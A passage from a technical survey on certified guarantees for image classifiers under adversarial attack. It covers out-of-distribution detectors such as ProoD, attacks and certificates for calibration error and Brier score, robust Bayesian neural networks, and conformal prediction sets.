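Training with equal numbers of normal images and outliers makes the detector too likely to flag inputs as outliers, so Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to its logit before training the classifier with it. This improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. For example, an upper limit of −2 on the logit gives q̄ = 0.12 and a confidence cap of 0.21. With Δ = 3, the value used for CIFAR-10, q̄ rises to 0.73 and the cap to 0.76.

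ProoD also removes the overconfidence far from the data. The detector's logit is a constant b minus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. Training keeps the weights positive, and the values are never negative because they come out of a ReLU. Along a line leading away from the data, the values eventually change at a constant rate. If at least one keeps growing, the logit falls without limit, q approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no value keeps growing and found none in 100 attempts. Even in such a direction, the logit could not exceed b, so the confidence could not approach 1.

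The main results are for r = 0.01. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from OpenImages, a large photograph collection. Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs of nine types of animal, and its training outliers were ImageNet photographs outside those types.

| Normal data, outliers | Method | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
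| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | OE | 94.91% | 91.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | GOOD80 | 87.39% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | OE | 77.25% | 77.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 77.16% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | OE | 97.10% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | ProoD | 97.25% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

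ProoD matches OE in accuracy and nearly matches it in clean detection, while its guarantee on CIFAR-10 is close to GOOD80's. On CIFAR-100, GOOD could not be trained to an accuracy above 25%. ProoD's guaranteed and attacked figures in the table differ by less than a percentage point, so a better verifier would barely improve the guarantee. The small detector is the main limit, because by the formula above the combined system's guarantee cannot exceed the detector's. On its own, the detector separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with a guaranteed AUC of 57.1%. Meinke and colleagues tried ten detector designs of different sizes, and the larger ones were no better.

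An operator has to choose a confidence threshold for accepting inputs, and the results at a fixed threshold are much worse than the AUC suggests. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, ProoD also accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 99.7% of attacked ones. These rates were measured directly, so loose bounds don't explain them. The AUC compares an attacked outlier's confidence with that of all normal images, but the outlier passes the threshold if its confidence exceeds that of the lowest-confidence 5%.

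The study also shows why other methods' reported results under attack need caution. ATOM trains on deliberately chosen difficult outliers, and its published results showed almost perfect detection under attack at a radius of 8/255. Using stronger attacks at the smaller radius of 0.01, Meinke and colleagues reduced the published CIFAR-10 network's AUC to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 images. ACET's results varied widely between training runs. A published ACET network kept an AUC of 80.5% on the same task, while one that Meinke and colleagues retrained on OpenImages kept 4.0%.

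### Later detectors

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) puts a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. The resulting system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's detector, so the guaranteed AUC stays at about 59.5%, averaged over several outlier sets. The attacked AUC rises from 64.2% to 83.2%. Some of that rise may be due to a weaker attack, because the system's random noise disturbs the gradients that the attack follows.

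They also use randomised smoothing to derive a confidence cap for any classifier. If the smoothed network's highest probability at x is p, and p is above one half, then within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) its confidence is at most

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.6 the cap is 0.80. From about p = 0.67 it exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee. The theorem does not cover p below one half, where a good detector puts its outliers. The evaluation gives these outliers a score of 0, as if they had been detected perfectly, although confidence cannot be below 1/K. For normal images, it uses upper limits on confidence, but a valid guarantee needs their actual confidence or a lower limit. The resulting "guaranteed" AUCs, 89.0% for DISTRO and 97.2% for ATOM, are therefore not lower limits on the worst case. The argument behind the theorem would support a valid guarantee, because at any fixed distance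 r the smoothed confidence is at most p + √(2/π) · r/σ, however low p is.

Attacks still defeat standard detectors. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255, and the AUC of its confidence score fell to 3.8%. Their method, ROSS, takes the median score over 25 noisy copies of the input and adds a bonus if the score is both high and stable. ROSS raised the AUC to 52.7%, and to 58.8% with a different underlying score. These AUCs were measured under attack and are not certified, and the attack used the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS.

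Other certificates from 2026 cover different properties. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a classifier refuses every adversarial example within a given Euclidean distance, with some false alarms. The guarantee concerns altered images of known classes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive, and limits both their false alarms and the contamination of their stored examples. When outliers were moved towards normal data, these limits held at every distance tested, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% a quarter of the way there and to 0.4% at three quarters.

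### Which inputs the guarantee covers

GOOD and ProoD certify a cap on confidence within the box around one outlier at a time. The guaranteed AUC is an average over the outliers in a test set, and it can be very different for another set. GOOD100 on MNIST has a guaranteed AUC of 99.4% for grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.3% for letters. An operator can't compute the caps in advance for objects that nobody has thought to collect. ProoD's far-from-data guarantee doesn't require collecting outliers, but it applies to inputs far outside the range of valid pixel values.

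*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) starts from the output instead and encloses the whole region of inputs that a network classifies as familiar with at least 90% confidence. Any input outside the enclosure, including an unforeseen outlier, would be guaranteed to fall below that confidence, but the test network was trained on only two clusters of points.

These caps do not stop an attacker from lowering the confidence on normal images, which would trigger false alarms. ProoD can be combined with a classifier that resists these attacks, though such classifiers are usually less accurate.

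The results also depend on the outliers used in training. Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive labels. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the switch lowered ProoD's clean AUC from 96.0% to 89.8% but raised its guaranteed AUC from 41.9% to 46.1%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it lowered the guaranteed AUC from 23.1% to 17.3%.

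## Worst-case bounds on calibration

A cap on confidence suits inputs that belong to no class. On ordinary inputs, confidence should instead match how often the network is right. If it makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. A hospital that sends every scan below 90% confidence to a doctor relies on this match, because the match determines how many errors go unreviewed. An attacker can disrupt the match without changing any predicted labels, so a certificate that covers only the labels doesn't prevent the attack.

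### Two measures of calibration

Let zₙ be the confidence of prediction n, and let cₙ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The top-label Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cₙ − zₙ)².

Suppose a network makes two correct predictions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.6. The squared gaps between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.153. A lower score is better. The score also depends on accuracy, since a network that is often wrong can't score well even if its confidence is well calibrated.

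The expected calibration error isolates the mismatch. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. This is the same as

calibration error = (1/N) Σₘ |Σ (cₙ − zₙ)|,

where the inner sum runs over the predictions in bin m. Within a bin, positive and negative gaps cancel. They have to, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and only an average can equal 80%.

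The measured calibration error depends on the bins. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, the gaps in the example are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.6, which add up to −0.2, so the error is 0.067. With bins of width 0.2 it is 0.133, and with bins of width 0.1, where nothing cancels, it is 0.333. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues point out in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) that no method can estimate the true calibration error from data without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. They derive upper limits that hold with high probability under such assumptions, for example that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. These limits account for sampling error but not for an attacker who alters the inputs.

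### Attacks that leave the labels alone

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The attack takes one gradient step that moves a correctly classified image towards the decision boundary, or a misclassified one away from it. If the predicted label changes, the attack repeats with a smaller step. The changes to the image can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because no image has to cross the boundary. Under the strongest version they tried, about 20% of the most confident predictions of an ImageNet classifier were wrong. The attacker must know the true labels.

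One example is a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender can push future defaulters above the confidence threshold, and a monitor that tracks only accuracy will not detect the attack.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, worked out how bad the damage can get. Suppose a network with K classes has accuracy q, and an attacker can set its confidence freely without changing any label. The worst choice is 100% confidence in every wrong prediction and the minimum, 1/K, in every correct one. The calibration error is then

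(1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

For a network with ten classes and 90% accuracy, this is 91%. High accuracy gives almost no protection if the attacker is strong enough. Obadinma and colleagues also tested a range of defences and found that all had significant limitations. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends such attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked image classifiers with PGD and stopped each search before the label changed. They measured calibration error using bins with equal numbers of predictions. The table shows the most damaging of their four attacks in each case.

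| Data and radius | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, r = 2/255 | Ordinary | 3.70% | 47.23% |
| ImageNet, r = 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.03% | 13.54% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Ordinary | 3.06% | 18.79% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.69% | 25.59% |

The attack on the ordinary ImageNet network lowered the probability of the true class. It did slightly less damage at 3/255 than at a smaller radius, with an error of 46.92%. The larger box contains the smaller one, so the true worst-case error cannot fall as the radius grows, and the attack must have missed the worst case at 3/255.

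*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that adversarial training should make it harder to reduce a network's confidence, because networks are least certain near their decision boundaries and the training keeps inputs from crossing them. On ImageNet, adversarial training did help under attack, but it also made calibration worse when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a larger calibration error without an attack than the ordinary network had under attack. The adversarially trained network was mostly underconfident, since an attack that raised its confidence reduced its calibration error from 20.69% to 11.92%.

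Emde and colleagues describe another use for these attacks. Operators of safety-critical systems often monitor a model's calibration and withdraw the model when its calibration deteriorates. An attacker can therefore take the system out of service by deliberately making calibration worse.

### Certifying the Brier score

The certified Brier score of Emde and colleagues is an upper limit on the score when every input may move by up to r. It requires two certificates for each prediction. The first guarantees that the label stays the same, so cₙ is fixed, and the second guarantees that the confidence stays between a lower limit lₙ and an upper limit uₙ.

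The worst case then follows directly. A correct prediction does most damage at its lowest confidence and a wrong one at its highest. Since each input has its own perturbation, all of them can be at their worst at once:

certified Brier score = (1/N) [Σ over correct predictions (1 − lₙ)² + Σ over wrong predictions uₙ²].

Suppose the three confidences in the example, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, have the ranges [0.8, 0.95], [0.5, 0.85] and [0.4, 0.8]. The worst values are 0.8 and 0.5 for the correct predictions and 0.8 for the wrong one. The squared gaps are then 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, so the score can rise from 0.153 to at most 0.31. This limit is exact for the given ranges, and it is sound if the ranges and the label certificates are sound.

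Emde and colleagues get the ranges from randomised smoothing, with a result by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. If the smoothed network has confidence z and the noise has standard deviation σ, then within a Euclidean distance r the confidence stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + r/σ).

For z = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the range is [0.63, 0.91]. Doubling σ to 1 narrows it to [0.72, 0.86]. A second version also uses the distribution of the confidence over the noisy copies, which gives tighter ranges in practice.

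More noise makes the starting score worse but slows its rise as r grows. At r = 0.25, the certified score was about twice the ordinary score for lightly smoothed networks and less than 1.5 times for heavily smoothed ones. Each prediction used 100,000 noisy copies and may fall outside its certified limits with a probability of 0.001. Such failures would change the average score by at most about 0.001.

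More importantly, the score includes only predictions whose label is certified at radius r. The formula does not cover the others, which could change from correct to wrong under attack. A network can have a good certified Brier score because only its easiest inputs are certified, so the score has to be read together with certified accuracy.

### Why calibration error is harder to bound

The confidences that maximise the Brier score do not always maximise the calibration error, because gaps in the same bin can cancel. In the example, the worst confidences for the Brier score are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. With bins of width 0.2, the first and third predictions both fall in the top bin, where their gaps of 0.2 and −0.8 partly cancel. The calibration error is (0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.367. If the attacker lowers the third confidence to 0.79, the third prediction moves to the bin below and the gaps no longer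 cancel. The Brier score falls slightly, to 0.305, but the calibration error rises to (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.79)/3 = 0.497.

The worst case therefore depends on which bin each prediction falls in. Here the first prediction's range overlaps one bin and the other two ranges overlap three each, so there are nine possible assignments. With 2,000 predictions and three possible bins for each, there are 3²⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments.

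Emde and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program whose objective is the calibration error. Each pair of prediction and bin has a binary variable and a confidence variable. The constraints put each prediction in exactly one bin that overlaps its confidence range, and keep its confidence within both that range and the bin.

They solve the program with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which lets the on/off variables take values between 0 and 1, improves the assignments and the confidences in turn, and gradually increases a penalty that pushes the variables back to 0 or 1. It processed 7,000 predictions and 15 bins in under two minutes on one graphics card.

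ADMM is not guaranteed to find the maximum of a problem like this. It returns one permitted set of confidences, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum, while a certificate needs an upper bound. Emde and colleagues therefore call the result the approximate certified calibration error. In their comparison, ADMM found errors up to about 20 percentage points higher than a simpler search, gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the calibration error, which shows how much a search can miss. The approximate error also differs from the error measured under an actual attack, because the confidence ranges are loose and there may be no real input that produces the confidences ADMM chose.

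A sound upper limit on the calibration error can be computed without a solver. Cancellation can only reduce the error, so for any choice of bins it is at most the average size of the gaps. In the example, the largest possible gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the calibration error is at most 0.5. The square root of the certified Brier score is also a valid limit, because an average is never larger than the square root of the average square. In the example, this limit is √0.31, or about 0.56.

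This limit provides a check on the published results if both scores for a network come from the same images. For one ImageNet network at r = 3, ADMM found an error of 80.9%, and the root of the certified Brier score is 81.4%, so ADMM missed the maximum by at most half a point. For a CIFAR-10 network at r = 0.05, the two figures are 10.9% and 29.5%, so the maximum could be much higher than the error ADMM found. A smaller gap at large radii is plausible because the confidence ranges there are wide enough to put correct predictions in low bins and wrong ones in high bins, so their calibration errors don't cancel.

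### Training against calibration attacks

Adversarial calibration training, also by Emde and colleagues, takes a network already adversarially trained for randomised smoothing and trains it for ten more passes through the data. For each batch, it searches for the input changes that make calibration worst, then updates the weights to reduce the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the changed inputs. One variant searches for a high Brier score, while the other searches for a high calibration error, using ADMM steps to choose the bins.

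This training uses inputs found by a search and a loss that is not a proven bound, so it is not certified training in the sense used here. The certificates come from smoothing, which is applied afterwards.

The table gives the approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10. At each radius, it shows the best result among networks with similar certified accuracy. The "plain" column is a control in which the extra training used ordinary adversarial examples.

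| Radius | Certified accuracy | Before extra training | Plain | Brier variant | Calibration-error variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.99% | 9.97% | 10.06% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.15% | 27.07% | 27.22% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 42.72% | 41.32% | 42.16% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 51.71% | 52.13% | 47.08% |

The error changes little at the two smallest radii. At r = 0.5 it drops by seven to eight points, but the plain control achieves almost all of that drop. The choice of attack makes a clear difference only at r = 1.0, where the calibration-error variant reduces the error from 56.36% to 47.08%, and the control accounts for half of that reduction.

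The result at r = 1.0 holds even if ADMM missed the maximum. The best network from the calibration-error variant has a certified Brier score of 0.2487, so its calibration error can't exceed √0.2487, or 49.9%, for any permitted confidences. ADMM found permitted confidences with a calibration error of at least 51.71% for every network in the control group. But each network's error is measured only on its certified predictions, so these figures may cover different images.

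A limit of 47% or 50% has little practical use, because it allows average confidence to be far from accuracy. At large radii, certified accuracy and calibration also conflict, because certified accuracy benefits from a large margin between the top class and the others, and large margins encourage overconfidence.

On other data sets, at r = 1.0, the calibration-error variant reduced the approximate error from 60.18% to 49.68% on SVHN and from 60.46% to 53.11% on CIFAR-100, but only from 66.09% to 64.99% on ImageNet. These comparisons lack the plain control, so some of the gains may come from training for longer.

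### Choosing a Lipschitz constant by calibration

The usual way to correct a trained network's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number T chosen on held-out data. The best T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, connect T with the Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how fast the logits can change. Dividing the logits by T also divides L by T. But this does not make the network any more robust. The difference between two logits changes by at most √2 · L per unit of Euclidean distance, so a correct prediction is certified within the radius

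margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the true logit minus the highest other logit. With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the radius is 0.21. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the margin to 1.5 and L to 5, and the radius is still 0.21. To gain robustness, L has to be limited during training, so that the network learns a wide margin under the limit.

LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, finds that limit automatically. It reserves 10% of the training data. After each pass through the rest, it computes the best temperature on the reserved data and updates

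L ← L/T.

If L is 40 and the best temperature T is 1.25, the new limit is 32. The limit tightens for an overconfident network and loosens for an underconfident one until T is close to 1. LiST then fixes L and continues training on all the data, including the reserved part. On CIFAR-10, four starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to final limits of about 34.7, within 3% of each other.

LiST moves the result towards robustness by subtracting an offset from the true class's logit when computing the training loss, so the network needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. The table compares networks on CIFAR-10. "CAAT" is a defence by Obadinma and colleagues that trains on calibration attacks. The attacked and certified accuracies are for different radii, so the true worst case does not necessarily lie between them.

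| Network | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Attacked accuracy, r = 0.5 | Certified accuracy, r = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 4.72% | 0.28% | none |
| PGD training | 86.99% | 7.67% | 61.88% | none |
| CAAT | 88.83% | 8.30% | 58.08% | none |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 0.79% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
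| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 1.17% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

LiST has the lowest calibration error in the comparison, but the other networks did not get temperature scaling. Temperature scaling would probably remove much of the 13.46% error of the L = 4 network without affecting its certified accuracy, which is already close to that of LiST with an offset of 3. LiST's main benefit is that it replaces a search over values of L.

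The certified accuracy without an offset is also uncertain. The table's figures are averages over three runs, and the standard deviation for this figure is 1.76 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives a certified accuracy of 25.78% and a calibration error of 1.27% for what appears to be the same setting.

LiST certifies the predicted labels, but Chiron and colleagues measure calibration only on unaltered images. A low calibration error on those images does not bound the error under attack. The Lipschitz constant would give a range for each confidence, and these ranges could be used in the formula for the certified Brier score, but they would be wide. At L = 34.7 and r = 0.14, the difference between two logits can change by almost 7. With two classes, a prediction with a logit difference of 8 has a confidence of 99.97%, and the certificate would allow that confidence to fall to about 75%.

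### Bounding one confidence bin at a time

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration error of each confidence bin separately, for classifiers of medical images. Their method needs no extra training and works with any network that provides gradients. Its bound for a bin is the sum of three terms:

- the difference between accuracy and average confidence in the bin, measured on unaltered validation images,
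- a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality,
- L·r, where L is meant to limit how fast the confidence of any image in the bin can change.

Suppose a bin contains 500 images, with an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 86%. The bound's first term is 0.06. The second is also 0.06 at a failure probability of 5%. If L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the third is 0.05, so the bound is 0.17. To keep images from moving between bins, the method counts only those whose confidence is at least L·r from the bin's edges.

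CalCErt can underestimate L, which has to limit how fast the confidence changes everywhere within distance r of each image. It measures the length of the confidence gradient only at the images themselves and uses the largest value in the bin, but confidence is often flat at an image and steeper nearby. For example, if a two-class network has a confidence of 99% and an attacker can change the difference between its logits by 20 per unit of distance, the gradient has length 0.99 × 0.01 × 20, or about 0.2. At r = 0.1, CalCErt therefore allows for a change of 0.02. But the attacker can reduce the difference from 4.6 to 2.6, which lowers the confidence to 93%, a change of 0.06.

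The sampling term also has a gap. It is supposed to bound the difference between accuracy under attack and accuracy on the validation images, but Hoeffding's inequality does not account for predicted labels that an attack changes. If confidence provably stays above one half, the label cannot change, because another class would first have to match its confidence. This guarantee does not cover bins below one half. Some bins also contain very few images, and Fillioux and colleagues use one overall sampling margin instead of a separate one for each bin.

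The tests used 11 sets of medical images at r = 0.1, with random noise and four gradient attacks. "Coverage" here means the share of bins in which the measured error stayed below the bound, not the coverage of prediction sets. On the eight data sets where validation and test images were similar, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99. Two baselines that used the error on perturbed validation images as the bound reached less than 0.5. On the other three data sets, where the test images differed, coverage for a ResNet-18 was only 0.23 to 0.57.

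Each violation disproves the bound for that bin, and a stronger attack might find more. The bounds are also loose. On the eight similar data sets, the bound differed from the measured error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two smaller of the three main networks. CalCErt therefore gives a cautious estimate of calibration under attack, but not a certificate. Fillioux and colleagues call it an exploratory first step and acknowledge that the gradient is only an approximation.

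### Interval bounds for calibration

Nobody appears to have published a method that trains a network with IBP to limit its calibration error. Emde and colleagues mention IBP as one of several alternatives to smoothing for certifying labels and confidence, and IBP's ranges could be used directly in their Brier formula.

For example, suppose IBP bounds the logits of a two-class network, putting the predicted class in [2, 3] and the other class in [0, 1]. The difference is between 1 and 3, so the label cannot change and the confidence stays between 73% and 95%. The prediction adds at most 0.27², or 0.07, to the sum of squared gaps if it is correct, and at most 0.95², or 0.91, if it is wrong. This certificate would hold with certainty rather than with high probability, and would need no noisy copies.

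Gradients can flow through these bounds, so the certified Brier score could serve as a training loss, but its benefit for calibration is doubtful. A network usually gets most of its training images right, and for those the loss would only raise the lowest confidence in the box, which certified training for robustness already does. Few wrong predictions would remain to train the network to lower its confidence, so the loss would probably need held-out data, as LiST does. It would also have to handle predictions that IBP cannot certify, since these may be correct at some points in the box and wrong at others.

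## Bayesian networks and prediction sets under attack

A calibration certificate bounds the errors in the confidence of a single network with fixed weights. Bayesian neural networks express uncertainty by averaging the outputs of many networks, and conformal prediction by returning a set of labels instead of one. Both are vulnerable to attacks, and researchers have developed guarantees for each.

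### Training a distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights, called the posterior, which favours weights that explain the training data well:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × likelihood of the training labels given w.

To make a prediction, the operator draws N sets of weights from the posterior, runs the N networks and averages their class probabilities. On a clear handwritten seven, three sampled networks might give "seven" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for an average of 0.88. On an unfamiliar image they might disagree, giving 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and the average of 0.4 indicates an uncertain prediction.

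The usual likelihood depends only on the training images themselves. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replaced it with a robust likelihood that also depends on the worst image in the surrounding box:

p(y | x, w) = λ · σ_y(x) + (1 − λ) · min σ_y(x′).

Here σ_y is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the true class y, and the minimum is over all x′ within distance r of x. The main experiments use λ = 1/4.

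Each sampled set of weights defines an ordinary network, so IBP applies unchanged and gives a lower limit on this minimum. If a network assigns the true class a probability of 0.8 at the image and IBP gives a lower limit of 0.4 over the box, the robust likelihood is at least 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

The robust likelihood's values for the different classes don't add up to 1, because each class has its own worst image. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a well-defined probability. If a two-class network's probability for the first class varies between 0.3 and 0.7 over the box, the worst case is 0.3 for each class, and the two values add up to 0.6. This shortfall penalises weights that make the network's output vary within the box, as intended, but the result isn't a Bayesian posterior in the strict sense. The certificates computed after training don't depend on whether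 it is one.

The exact posterior of a realistic network is intractable, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference usually assumes that the posterior is a Gaussian and adjusts its mean and spread. In the robust version, each step draws a set of weights, runs IBP, and uses the gradient to reduce the negative logarithm of the bound plus a term that keeps the Gaussian close to the prior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead samples weights by simulating a particle moving through an energy landscape, where low energy means high posterior probability. Its robust version includes the IBP bound in the energy.

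To certify a prediction, the method runs IBP on each of the N sampled networks and averages the bounds. Suppose there are two networks, and IBP shows that the true class has a probability of at least 0.7 in the first and 0.4 in the second, while its only rival has at most 0.3 and 0.6. The averaged bounds are 0.55 for the true class and 0.45 for the rival, so the prediction is certified even though the second network's bounds alone would not certify it. This guarantee assumes a fixed list of sampled networks, and if the operator draws new weights for every prediction, it holds only with high probability.

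The best certified accuracy at r = 0.1 was about 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10 it was about 50% at 1/255. With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy was zero on MNIST and close to zero on CIFAR-10. Training with PGD instead of IBP gave MNIST networks about 80% accuracy under attack, but their certified accuracy was still zero. The Bayesian figures are well below those for single networks. In the CTBENCH comparison, IBP training certified 98.26% of MNIST images at the same radius, though with a different architecture from the Bayesian MNIST networks, which had only one hidden layer.

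In experiments, robust training also seemed to improve uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Wicker and colleagues plotted the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. On MNIST, robust training raised entropy for pictures of clothing, while the networks stayed confident on digits. On CIFAR-10, most networks trained in the standard way were more confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, and robust training usually reversed this. But it also raised entropy overall, and accuracy was around 60%, so part of the change may be a general loss of confidence. No bound covers the entropy of altered OOD images.

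### Intervals over the weights

Averaging bounds over N sampled networks doesn't cover a Gaussian posterior, which contains infinitely many networks. To cover it, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw a set of weights, put an interval around each one, and propagate the weight and input intervals through the network together. Each product then involves two intervals, and its extremes are among the four products of their endpoints. For a weight in [1, 2] and a value in [−1, 3], these four products are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the result lies in [−2, 6].

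The output interval holds for every network in the weight box and every input in the input box. This gives two kinds of guarantee. To illustrate them, suppose two separate weight boxes hold 50% and 30% of the posterior probability. Networks in the first box assign the true class a probability between 0.80 and 0.95, and networks in the second assign it a probability between 0.70 and 0.90.

- If a rule requires at least 0.75, only the first box is proved safe. A network drawn from the posterior therefore obeys the rule for the whole input box with a probability of at least 50%.
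- The averaged prediction is at least 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.61, counting the missing 20% of the posterior as 0. Counting it as 1 gives an upper limit of 0.945.

Upper bounds on the probabilities of all classes together cap the network's confidence, so the method can also certify uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For a network trained on MNIST with the robust likelihood, the bounds guaranteed confidence below 0.4 on clothing pictures up to r = 0.06, but gave no guarantee at r = 0.10. For a network that separates two kinds of traffic sign, Wicker and colleagues certified confidence below 0.55 within a radius of 2/255 around 398 of 400 random-noise images. They did the same for eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign ones. This network was only 72% accurate. Standard training reached 98% accuracy, but they could not certify any of the images for the resulting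 network.

The largest experiment involved 40 small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. The researchers divided the input space into 1.8 million boxes. In 74.0% of them, the probability of drawing a safe network was provably above 0.98, and in 20.6% it was provably below 0.05.

The stated settings do not seem to fit these results. The MNIST and aircraft experiments used five weight boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. A normally distributed weight has a 98.76% chance of falling within that range. The Gaussian posterior treats the weights as independent, so a box over 1,000 weights holds at most 0.9876¹⁰⁰⁰ of the probability, or about four parts in a million. The MNIST network has about 100,000 weights, so five such boxes would hold almost none of the probability, and the formula would return limits close to 0 and 1. A single box would have to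 extend about 4.9 standard deviations in each direction to hold 90% of the probability, which would loosen the output intervals considerably. It is unclear how the reported bounds follow from the formula. Certificates for HMC don't have this problem, because the posterior is a finite list of weights and each box shrinks to a point.

A correct bound on the average can hide a minority of networks that misclassify the input. Suppose the wrong class trails the true one by 0.6 in nine sampled networks and leads by 0.8 in the tenth. On average it trails by 0.46, which looks safe. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the average over only the worst cases. In this example, the wrong class leads by 0.8 in the worst 10%. The method samples both inputs and weights, so its bounds hold with high probability and describe random inputs,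 but an attacker may pick a rare input that the sample missed.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns any classifier's output into a set of labels. The probability that this set contains the true label, called coverage, is at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. Smaller sets are more informative, and a set of all the labels is useless despite its perfect coverage.

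Split conformal prediction scores each label by how badly it fits the input, for example with 1 minus its predicted probability. It computes the score of the true label for each of n calibration examples held out from training. The threshold q is the kth lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most q.

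Take nine calibration scores:

0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90.

With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q = 0.60 and the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4. If an image has probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.42 for cat and 0.08 for fox, its set is {dog, cat}.

The guarantee requires the new example and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It is at most q if it is among the eight lowest, which happens 80% of the time. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated.

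An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker alters the new image but not the calibration images. If the attacker changes the dog image in the example so that the network outputs 0.30 for dog, 0.62 for cat and 0.08 for fox, the prediction set becomes {cat}. The set no longer contains the true label, but it looks more certain because it is smaller. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attack can instead leave coverage intact but make the sets too large to use.

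### Restoring coverage with verified bounds

In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) restore the guarantee by using a verifier to bound the network's probabilities over all inputs within distance r. Their method, VRCP, has two versions.

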